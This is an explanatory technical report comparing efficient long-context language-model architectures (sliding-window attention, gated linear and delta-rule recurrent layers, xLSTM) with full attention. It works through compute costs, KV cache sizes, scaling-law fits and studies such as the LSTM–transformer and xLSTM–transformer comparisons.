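# Do efficient long-context language models match full attention as training compute and context length grow?

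## What full attention costs and what replaces it

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its context is the set of tokens it can use for a prediction, whether a user typed them or the model produced them. Nearly all large models build on the transformer, a 2017 design whose central operation is attention. At each position, the model scores earlier positions for relevance and draws information from those that score well. With full attention, it can draw on every earlier token in the context. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have spent years looking for layers that need less. An efficient architecture uses such layers in place of some or all of the full-attention layers.

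Forecasts of AI systems that work through whole code bases or months of correspondence depend on how much compute long context requires. If an efficient architecture matches full attention at large scale, that requirement falls a long way, and the saving grows with the length of the text. If efficient architectures match full attention only on short text, anyone who extrapolates from small experiments on short text will misjudge long tasks in particular.

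### Attention, the cache and the window

Each attention layer turns every token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the output at position $t$ as

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_s$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In words: compare the current query with the key of every token so far, then average their values, giving more weight to keys that fit. A layer runs many such "heads" side by side. It keeps each earlier token as a separate entry and overwrites none of them, so a sharp enough score can pick one name out of a hundred thousand tokens.

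A model with full attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The 8-billion-parameter model that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. Every token therefore adds 2 × 8 × 128 × 32 = 65,536 numbers to the cache, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number. At 128K tokens, the cache for a single conversation takes up 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights, and the model has to read all of it to produce each new token.

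Sliding-window attention keeps the same formula and shortens the sum to the last $w$ tokens:

$$o_t=\sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t}\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_s$$

The layer attends to tokens inside the window as full attention would, but it has no access to tokens outside it. It can therefore delete the old keys and values, so its cache stops growing at $w$ tokens. Information from more distant tokens can still reach a token indirectly, because the tokens in its window may carry information they picked up from their own windows in the layer below.

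### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer gives up separate entries altogether. Drop the softmax (and the scaling) from full attention, and the sum regroups:

$$\sum_{s\le t} v_s\,(k_s^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{s\le t} v_s k_s^\top\Big)\,q_t$$

The bracket on the right is the recurrent state, $S_t$, a matrix whose size does not depend on $t$. The layer adds each new token to the state and then discards that token's key and value. If all keys were at right angles to one another, multiplying the state by an old unit-length key would return exactly the value stored with it. When keys overlap, the multiplication returns a mixture of values. In a text longer than $d$ tokens, some keys must overlap, because a $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another.

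Adding forever would bury the state under old material, so gated linear attention shrinks it a little before each write:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

The model computes the gate $\alpha_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, from each token and multiplies the existing state by it, so everything in the state fades by the same factor regardless of importance. A constant gate of 0.999 would leave 37% of a token's contribution to the state after 1,000 more tokens and about 0.03% after 8,000. A trained model can keep the gate closer to 1 when the state contains useful information. Mamba-2 has this form, and xLSTM, another recurrent design, shares the basic structure.

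The delta rule makes a more selective edit. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined it with the gate in a layer named Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Setting $\alpha_t=1$ gives the plain delta rule. The layer looks up the state's current value for $k_t$, subtracts a fraction $\beta_t$ of it, and adds the same fraction of the new value $v_t$. If $k_t$ has length one and $\beta_t=1$, the next lookup with that key returns only $v_t$. With $\beta_t=0$, the state doesn't change. The update shifts values stored under other keys in proportion to those keys' overlap with $k_t$, so values under orthogonal keys stay the same.

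Each mechanism compensates for a weakness in the other. As Yang and colleagues argue, a gate alone can drop one stale fact only by fading all the others with it. The delta rule alone edits one association at a time, so it cannot clear the state quickly when the subject changes. Among later refinements, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each channel of the key its own rate of fading, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) lets the model control separately how much to erase and how much to write. These refinements improve the selection of what to keep in the state but don't make the state larger.

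With 32 heads of 128 × 128 numbers in each of 32 layers, that state takes about 34 megabytes, the size the Llama model's KV cache reaches after 256 tokens. Actual designs use other head shapes, and some have considerably larger states, but at 128K tokens the state is still orders of magnitude smaller than the KV cache.

A linear model uses recurrent layers throughout and has no softmax attention. A hybrid mixes layer types, and the most important difference among hybrids is whether they keep some full-attention layers. If one layer in four keeps full attention, the attention operations and the growing part of the cache both fall to roughly a quarter, but they still scale with context length in the same way. Sparse attention selects a subset of the earlier tokens for each query and attends only to those, though it usually still stores all of them. This reduces arithmetic and reading time but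 leaves most of the memory use unchanged.

### The cost of training, per token

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights coding model, derives a total of about $6N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. Processing a token takes $2N$ operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or $4N$.

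Attention comes on top, because comparing tokens with one another involves no weights. For a text of $S$ tokens and a model of width $d$, multiplying queries by keys costs $2Sd$ operations per token and layer, and averaging the values costs another $2Sd$. The backward pass brings the sum to $12Sd$. Tokens consult only earlier tokens, however, so on average half of the comparisons drop out and $6Sd$ remains. With $L$ layers:

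$$\text{training cost per token}\approx 6N+6\,L\,d\,S$$

For the 8B Llama model, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the weights require 48 billion operations per token, and attention requires 786,432 for each token of context length. The two are equal at a context length of about 61,000 tokens. The table compares that model with the 405B model of the same family, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The context length in the last row exceeds the 128K tokens these models support.

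| Context length | Attention relative to the rest, 8B | Attention relative to the rest, 405B | KV cache, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 13% | 4% | 1.1 GB |
| 32K | 54% | 17% | 4.3 GB |
| 128K | 2.1 times | 67% | 17 GB |
| 1M | 17 times | 5.3 times | 137 GB |

Full attention's share of a model's compute rises with context length but, at a fixed context length, falls as the model gets larger. This is because compute for the weights grows with the square of the model's width, while compute for attention grows only in proportion to the width. In the 405B model, the two are not equal until the context reaches about 196,000 tokens.

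Meta pretrained these models on 8K-token sequences, then extended them to 128K. During that main stage, replacing every attention layer of the 8B model would have saved at most 12% of the operations. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives operation counts for a recurrent layer that could replace attention. By those counts, a state of the shape described above would add about 0.5% to the operations the weights require, at any sequence length. The large savings come in long-context training and when the models are used.

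Not all studies count compute this way, so their figures are hard to compare. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the attention term and then dropped it, which was reasonable for contexts of 1,024 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that others count attention as if each token also attended to later tokens, which doubles the term. Counted that way, attention takes as much compute as the rest of the 8B model at about 30,000 tokens. The choice of formula also affects extrapolation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with three compute formulas and got a different exponent from each.

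### Scaling laws

Those exponents belong to scaling laws, which are power laws fitted to the results of many training runs. Scaling laws nearly always predict the loss, which is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that when compute is used well, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Because this exponent is so small, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute, so a gap between two architectures that looks negligible on a chart may be equivalent to a fifth of the training compute.

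A budget can go into a larger model or into more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers to find the best split, and fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. They also trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss, a method called IsoFLOP. Both methods suggested growing model size and data in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training with the best split between the two is called compute-optimal. As a check, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher,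 and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised spending ten times the compute on a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Both teams studied ordinary transformers. If a training detail can shift the conclusion within one architecture, a comparison between two architectures needs a well-tuned training recipe for each.

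Most released models are not compute-optimal, because their makers also pay to run them, and a smaller model trained for longer costs less per answer. Under the $6ND$ approximation of training compute used in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), a model ten times smaller than the optimum, trained on ten times the tokens, uses the same compute but has a hundred times as many tokens per parameter. Meta's corpus of about 15 trillion tokens amounts to nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model. An efficient architecture that matches full attention at 20 tokens per parameter has therefore not yet been shown to do so at the ratios used for small released models.

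### What it means to match

Researchers mean different things when they say an efficient design "matches" full attention, which causes much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

In one sense, an efficient model matches full attention if it reaches the same loss with the same training compute. Operations saved on attention can then be used for more parameters or more data. If the exponent of −0.05 is accurate, using the 12% saved at 8K tokens this way lowers the loss by about 0.6%, and using the saving at 128K lowers it by nearly 6%. An efficient model's loss can therefore be higher by about that much at the same size and on the same data, and the model will still match full attention at equal compute. This comparison is valid only if the compute count includes attention operations. Beck and colleagues point out that the usual $6ND$ estimate ignores the difference between linear and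 quadratic designs.

Equal loss for equal parameters and tokens is a stricter standard. It ignores differences in compute and tests whether the efficient layer learns as much as full attention from the same text.

The remaining sense of "match" is equal ability on tasks that need distant text, such as finding a clause from page 3 of a contract while drafting page 200. Neither comparison of losses settles this, because loss is averaged over all tokens and most tokens are predictable from the words just before them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They used passages from reports, meeting transcripts, books and shorter documents, and tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model only the last few dozen tokens of a passage, then added earlier text until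 it confidently gave the right next token. In 75–80% of cases the last 96 tokens were enough, even in passages of up to 7,000 tokens.

That figure probably overstates the case for short context. Vakilian and colleagues kept only tokens that the model had predicted correctly and confidently with the full text in view, which leaves out many hard ones. The model often needed more context to reproduce its whole spread of probabilities. By contrast, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that each doubling of the context between 2K and 64K tokens made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. The two results are compatible if distant text slightly changes the probabilities of many tokens but determines the prediction for only a few. Similarly, Qiao and colleagues found that an 8B model's predictions were sensitive to tokens up to about 2,048 positions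 back, with only a low, flat sensitivity beyond that.

A hypothetical example shows how little those few tokens affect average loss. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a distant fact, and full attention gives that token a probability of 90%, while an efficient design that has lost the fact gives it 10%. The efficient design's loss is about 2.2 units higher on that token but only 0.011 higher averaged over all 200, which is roughly half a percent of a typical average loss of 2. That is slightly less than the 0.6% the efficient design gains at 8K by saving compute, so it could fail nearly every recall of this kind and still have lower loss than full attention at equal compute. To detect the failure, researchers need retrieval tests, loss by position (computed separately for each place in the context), or measures such as LongPPL, which averages only over tokens whose prediction depends on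 distant text.

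## The 2020 comparison of LSTMs and Transformers

Before transformers, the standard network for predicting text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997. An LSTM layer reads one token at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its cell state, from each token to the next:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The layer uses the current token and its own previous output to compute new content $\tilde c_t$ and two gates with values between 0 and 1. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old entry is kept, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new content is added. Like the recurrent layers in current models, an LSTM has to fit the whole past into a memory of fixed size. The early comparisons with transformers therefore also compared recurrence with full attention, but the recurrence was much weaker than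 in current models.

### Where in the text the LSTM fell behind

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same web text as their transformers, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The transformers had lower loss than LSTMs with the same number of parameters, not counting the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). To find out why, they compared the loss at each position in the context for models of similar size, at roughly 400,000, 2 to 3 million and 200 to 300 million parameters.

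The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as the transformers did. Within the first 100 tokens, the LSTMs' loss stopped falling, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the rest of the context. The LSTM formula allows a model to use information from 1,000 steps ago, but in practice the LSTMs stopped benefiting from more text well before that.

The average gap therefore depends on the context length used in the test. If the two designs tie on the first 100 tokens and the LSTM's loss is 0.2 higher on every later token, the average gap is 0.04 in a 128-token context, where 22% of positions lie beyond the tie, and 0.18 in a 1,024-token context, where 90% do. The real gap would grow faster than this, because the transformer's loss keeps falling at later positions.

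Kaplan and colleagues tracked a transformer's loss by position during training and found that it learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. A short training run therefore probably understates how much full attention gains from distant text, so comparing the models at that stage favors the recurrent one.

### Rankings that changed with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, asked whether the best architecture at one model size remains the best at another. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. Most were encoder-decoders, in which one half of the network processes the input and the other generates the output.

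None of the ten designs was an LSTM, but several reduced the compute attention needs or did not use attention. Lightweight convolutions mix each token only with its neighbours. The Performer replaces softmax with a simpler function, which makes it closely related to a recurrent layer with no gate. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, combines convolutions with attention. The table gives the loss of each, with the standard transformer's sizes in the header. The other designs' sizes differ somewhat, especially in the last two columns.

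| Architecture | Tiny (16M) | Small (60M) | Base (223M) | Large (738M) | XL (2.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size but behind at every larger size. Lightweight convolutions were 0.03 behind at the smallest size and 0.26 behind at the largest. Choosing an architecture by its results at the smallest size would therefore have led to a poor choice at the largest. The Performer was worse from the start and improved less with size. Its loss fell by 2.7% from base to large, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer.

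A small gap in loss also did not guarantee a small gap on tasks. The tiny convolutional model and tiny transformer had nearly the same loss, but after further training on language tasks, the convolutional model scored 49.5 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a given passage, and the transformer scored 73.6. Tay and colleagues note that the tasks in SuperGLUE, another of their tests, generally require a model to relate separate parts of its input, which convolutions are poorly suited to do.

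Tay and colleagues' fitted slopes are less reliable than their individual results. They fitted a line to quality against compute for each architecture, and the standard transformer had the steepest slope at 0.54, compared with 0.25 for the Performer and 0.23 for the Switch Transformer. But the Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, and many large models have since adopted that approach. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grows with compute. Tay and colleagues themselves warn that they scaled the largest Switch model badly. A low slope can result from poor scaling or training choices as well as from a poor architecture, and the Performer's slope is based on only four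 model sizes.

### An advantage that grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) revisited the LSTM and fitted scaling laws to both LSTMs and transformers. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual improvements in small models, the gains fell far short of that figure. They suspected that some improvements increase efficiency more when models are trained with more compute, and the main candidate was the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

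They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, using 40 tokens per parameter and sequences of 128 tokens. Each architecture got its own search for good learning rates. With $C$ for training compute in FLOPs, the fitted curves for the best loss at each budget were

$$L_{\text{transformer}}=1.9+86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

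The 1.9 is the unavoidable loss. An LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOPs ends up 3.36 above it, and the other curve predicts that a transformer reaches the same loss with $1.4\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, about a seventh of the compute. With $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the LSTM ends up 2.47 above the unavoidable loss, and the transformer needs $3.9\times10^{16}$ FLOPs to match it, about one twenty-sixth of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the LSTM needs 7.9 and 29 times as much compute as the transformer at nearly the same two levels of loss; the small differences come from rounding in the published exponents. This multiplier grows as $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute, because $1-0.067/0.093=0.28$. Each hundredfold increase in $C$ therefore makes the multiplier about 3.6 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a multiplier of about 77 for the amounts of compute used in 2017,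 when the transformer appeared.

They also trained a "retro" transformer, undoing four later changes to the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, and the four changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

The direction of the LSTM result is plausible, but the exponent comes from one rather handicapped LSTM design. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because a second made the model worse at every size they tried. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the embedding table takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. That leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, while the largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its embedding table. During training, the error signal in the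 LSTM travelled back at most 32 tokens, so the model was not directly trained to retain information for longer. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change how it scales, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

At 128 tokens, however, most positions fall in the range where Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs and Transformers perform equally well. The LSTM's loss of distant text therefore probably explains little of this gap, though it would widen the gap on longer sequences.

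### Offset or exponent

If one design needs $k$ times as much compute as another at every budget, the difference is a constant offset. The retro and modern transformers come close to this. If the exponents differ, $k$ changes with the budget, and a design that leads in small experiments can fall behind in large ones.

An offset is convenient for forecasting because one careful comparison at a small scale gives the multiplier for a model trained with a million times more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treated the transformer's advantage over earlier designs as an offset and estimated a single factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

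When the exponents differ, a forecaster has to measure at several compute budgets and extrapolate, and errors multiply. Extrapolating the two fitted curves to $10^{22}$ FLOPs gives the LSTM a disadvantage of a factor of about 340. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much such figures depend on the exponents. Their central estimate for all the algorithmic progress they could account for between 2012 and 2023 is a factor of 3,360. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding fixed the loss measured at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

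On a chart of loss, a growing compute disadvantage can also look constant. By the same fitted curves, the LSTM's loss at equal compute is 0.56 higher than the transformer's at both $10^{16}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs. But the multiple of the transformer's compute that the LSTM needs to match its loss grows almost fiftyfold over that range, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

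Researchers still disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current large language models, and that architecture and data affect only the coefficients. If they are right and efficient architectures belong to the same class, small experiments are a fair guide to large ones. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that the exponent does change for transformers that gain depth during training. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute, and the advantage over ordinary transformers grew with scale. Better data and training methods since 2020 may explain part of the 20-fold saving, but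 they would not explain why the advantage grew. Until this disagreement is resolved, researchers need to measure the exponent separately for each efficient architecture.

### How current recurrent layers differ

Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out later variants such as xLSTM, and current recurrent layers share little with the LSTMs in these experiments beyond a fixed-size memory. The cell state of an LSTM layer of width 4,096 is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A matrix state with 32 heads of 128 × 128 holds 128 times as many, and a query can look up single values in it, whereas an LSTM has no separate lookup step.

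Training differs just as much. An LSTM's gates depend on the layer's previous output, so the layer cannot start on token 1,000 until it has finished token 999. This makes training on long texts very slow, and one way to cope is to cut off the error signal after 32 tokens. In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the gates depend only on the layer's input, so the hardware can process many tokens at once, which makes training on long sequences practical. Designers also stack dozens of these layers, separated by the same feed-forward layers and normalisation that transformers use.

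These changes reversed the old result on compute in at least one comparison, where Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. The changes don't remove the cause of the plateau that Kaplan and colleagues saw, because the state still has a fixed size. A larger and better-managed state may only move the plateau from the first 100 tokens to somewhere in the thousands, and a test with a 1,024-token context would not show it.

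## xLSTM against Transformers in 672 training runs

By 2024, recurrent layers had improved enough for researchers to repeat the old comparison with models of useful size. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained three linear designs and a Llama transformer at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. One linear design never fades its state, another fades it at rates that don't depend on the text, and the third computes the rate from each token. Shen and colleagues reported that all three scaled about as well as the transformer.

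Their setup makes it hard to isolate the effect of data. They used 300 billion tokens at every model size, so the smallest models had about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest about 43. They also evaluated 1,376 checkpoints saved during training. A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually has a higher loss than a run planned to end there, because its learning rate has not yet come down. Hoffmann and colleagues had raised the same problem with the first scaling laws.

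In an October 2025 study, Beck and colleagues compared 292 transformer runs with 380 xLSTM runs, varying model size and the amount of training data separately. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Compute ranged from $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations per run, a factor of about 30,000.

### The two architectures

The xLSTM models are linear models. They alternate feed-forward layers with a recurrent layer called mLSTM, which has a matrix state $C_t$ and a running sum of keys $n_t$. Leaving out some rescaling that keeps the numbers in range, the layer computes

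$$C_t=f_tC_{t-1}+i_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad n_t=f_tn_{t-1}+i_tk_t,\qquad h_t=\frac{C_tq_t}{\max(|n_t^\top q_t|,\,1)}$$

The gate $f_t$ scales down the old state, and $i_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes the new token. Dividing by the term with $n_t$ stops the output from growing as the state fills up. In the largest xLSTM of the over-training experiments, each layer's state has 8 heads of 256 × 512 numbers, about a million in total. The matching transformer adds 8,192 numbers per layer to its KV cache with every token, so its cache is larger than that state after 128 tokens.

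That transformer follows Llama 2 and gives every query head its own keys and values. The newer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters shares each key-value head among four query heads, which makes the cache four times smaller. Sharing heads hardly changes the number of operations attention needs in training, but it matters for the speed results below.

Both architectures trained on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web documents, in sequences of 8,192 tokens unless stated otherwise. The training recipe came from an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. *xLSTM 7b* reports that this model's scores on downstream tasks were comparable to those of other models its size. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM models. In the over-training experiments, they list a second learning rate for four of the six xLSTM sizes and two of the six transformer sizes.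 These choices probably favour xLSTM slightly, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Counting attention and fitting the losses

The usual $6ND$ estimate leaves out attention, so it is a bad approximation for small models at 8K tokens. By the compute formula given earlier, attention adds 47% to the operations for the weights in the 162-million-parameter transformer and 16% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Beck and colleagues therefore counted all the operations in both architectures.

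For xLSTM, the operation count depends on how the layer runs in training. The layer splits the text into chunks of 64 tokens, compares tokens within each chunk much as attention does, and passes the state from one chunk to the next. In the largest model, these steps take about 1% as many operations as the weights do.

The researchers then fitted the results in two ways. For the IsoFLOP runs, they used five compute budgets between $6\times10^{18}$ and $6\times10^{20}$ operations and fitted a parabola to the losses of the different model sizes at each budget. The lowest point of each parabola gives the compute-optimal model size. They then fitted a power law, $N^*=A'C^a$, to the five optima to predict the optimal size $N^*$ at other budgets $C$, and a similar one to predict the optimal number of tokens.

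For the other method, they trained six sizes of each architecture at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, from 22 up to 2,200. They fitted a loss surface to 31 transformer runs and 35 xLSTM runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an extra exponent, $\gamma$, which improved the fit considerably. Beck and colleagues' plotted fit for xLSTM has $\alpha=0.73$, $\beta=0.67$, $\gamma=0.24$ and an unavoidable loss $E$ of about 1.12. The fit describes the measured runs well, but the individual constants are uncertain. For example, $E$ ranges from 1.07 to 1.20 depending on how strongly the fit discounts outliers.

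### Lower loss and larger optimal models

At every compute budget they tested, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. The result also held far beyond the compute-optimal number of tokens, where most small released models are trained. For each ratio of tokens to parameters, Beck and colleagues fitted $L=\lambda C^{-\eta}$. The xLSTM exponent stayed between 0.046 and 0.047 from 22 to 1,100 tokens per parameter, and the transformer's stayed between 0.047 and 0.050 from 22 to 550. A recurrent layer that stopped learning from additional data would have shown a falling exponent. (These values are smaller than the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs because this formula doesn't subtract the unavoidable loss first.)

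The IsoFLOP runs suggest that xLSTM leads because the same compute can train a larger model. At $10^{20}$ operations, the fitted optimum is 0.72 billion parameters for a transformer and 1.06 billion for an xLSTM, both trained on nearly the same number of tokens. xLSTM uses almost no compute to compare distant tokens, which leaves more for the extra parameters.

Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of compute-optimal models against their size, and both architectures fell close to a single line. At a billion parameters, the compute-optimal transformer and xLSTM have about the same loss, but the transformer takes $1.78\times10^{20}$ operations to train and the xLSTM $0.90\times10^{20}$. This suggests that xLSTM needs less compute, here by a factor of 1.98, but that its parameters are no better than a transformer's. With scaling exponents near 0.05, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3%.

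### What changes between 2K and 16K tokens

If the lead is a discount on attention, it should grow with the length of the training sequences. Beck and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP runs at 2K and 16K tokens, with fewer budgets. Their power laws give these optima for $10^{20}$ operations:

| Training context | Best transformer | Best xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2K | 0.81B parameters, 21B tokens | 1.11B parameters, 16B tokens |
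| 8K | 0.72B parameters, 18B tokens | 1.06B parameters, 17B tokens |
| 16K | 0.61B parameters, 15B tokens | 1.05B parameters, 17B tokens |

As context length grows from 2K to 16K, the compute-optimal transformer has a quarter fewer parameters and trains on over a quarter less data, because attention takes up a growing part of the compute budget. The compute-optimal xLSTM has about 5% fewer parameters and trains on slightly more data. A model size chosen at 2K would therefore be too large for a transformer trained at long context, but only slightly too large for an xLSTM.

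The transformer would also avoid much of this loss with a form of attention that needs less compute. The baseline uses full attention in every layer. A hybrid that kept full attention in one layer in four and used short sliding windows in the rest would avoid most of the extra operations at 16K without any recurrent layers. Beck and colleagues leave hybrids to future work.

The experiment also doesn't show how much either architecture gains from longer context. Beck and colleagues warn against comparing losses across context lengths, because cutting the documents into sequences of a different length changes the data. Web documents are often much shorter than 8,192 tokens, so a long sequence often contains several unrelated documents. The most distant tokens then help little with prediction, and a model with a fixed-size state loses little by not retaining them.

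### Is the discount only a discount?

The fitted values let us test whether the transformer needs more compute only because it uses more operations per token. Compute is operations per token times the number of tokens, so the transformer's extra compute at the same optimal size could come from more operations per token, more tokens, or both. If the two architectures learned equally well from the same text, models with the same size and loss should have seen about the same number of tokens, and all of the difference would come from operations per token. The table shows how much each factor contributes for models with a billion parameters.

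| Training context | Transformer's compute relative to xLSTM's | Factor from operations per token | Factor from number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.64 |
| 8K | 1.98 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| 16K | 2.59 | 1.90 | 1.36 |

The fits show the expected pattern in operations per token but exaggerate the effect at the longer context lengths, for which the formula gives smaller factors (1.08, 1.32 and 1.64 across the three lengths, for a transformer of about this size). The number of tokens does not fit the discount reading. At 2K, attention accounts for little of the compute, yet the transformer's optimum takes 75% more compute, nearly all of it for additional training data.

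Taken at face value, the last column means that xLSTM learns more from each token, in addition to its operations requiring less compute. At 8K, the billion-parameter transformer is trained on 22.8 billion tokens and the xLSTM on 16.4 billion. According to the fitted xLSTM surface, training the xLSTM on another 6.4 billion tokens would lower its loss by about 0.05.

The evidence for it is fragile, however. Near the bottom of an IsoFLOP curve, the loss hardly changes with size, so small errors in the measured losses shift the estimated optimum a lot. At the budget where the IsoFLOP fit puts the optimal xLSTM at a billion parameters, the loss surface puts it nearer 0.8 billion, and the predicted losses of those two models differ by less than 0.01. The argument also depends on the shared line of loss against size, which Beck and colleagues describe for the 8K runs and call a heuristic explanation.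 The models only have to fall close to that line, and a gap of 0.05 could be hard to see on a plot that covers a hundredfold range of compute.

Comparing an xLSTM and a transformer of the same size on the same number of tokens would show more directly whether xLSTM learns more per token. The runs at fixed ratios include such pairs, but Beck and colleagues present them as loss against compute, which combines the effects of using less compute per token and learning more from each token. The reduction in attention compute is well established because it follows from the operation counts, while xLSTM's advantage in learning per token is plausible but uncertain.

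### Does the lead grow or shrink with compute?

Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM fell further behind the transformer with every increase in compute, so the trend in the gap matters as much as its size. The factors below are the transformer's compute divided by the xLSTM's at the same optimal model size. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the largest IsoFLOP budget corresponds to about 2 billion parameters for the transformer and 2.8 billion for xLSTM.

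| Optimal size | 2K context | 8K context | 16K context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 1.72 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| 1B | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.59 |
| 8B | 1.77 | 1.65 | 2.53 |
| 67B | 1.80 | 1.37 | 2.48 |

At a context length of 8K, where the fit uses the most compute budgets, the lead narrows quickly. It would vanish at around 2 trillion parameters if both power laws continued to hold. At 16K the lead narrows only a little, and at 2K it widens slightly.

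The narrowing at 8K comes from a small difference in exponents. The compute-optimal model size grows as $C^{0.575}$ for the transformer and as $C^{0.547}$ for xLSTM. Training details alone can move these exponents by more than this difference. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.49 for transformers, and the gap between their result and 0.575 is three times the gap between the architectures. Beck and colleagues, citing Porian and colleagues, attribute the disagreement to training settings that they lacked the resources to tune separately for every model size.

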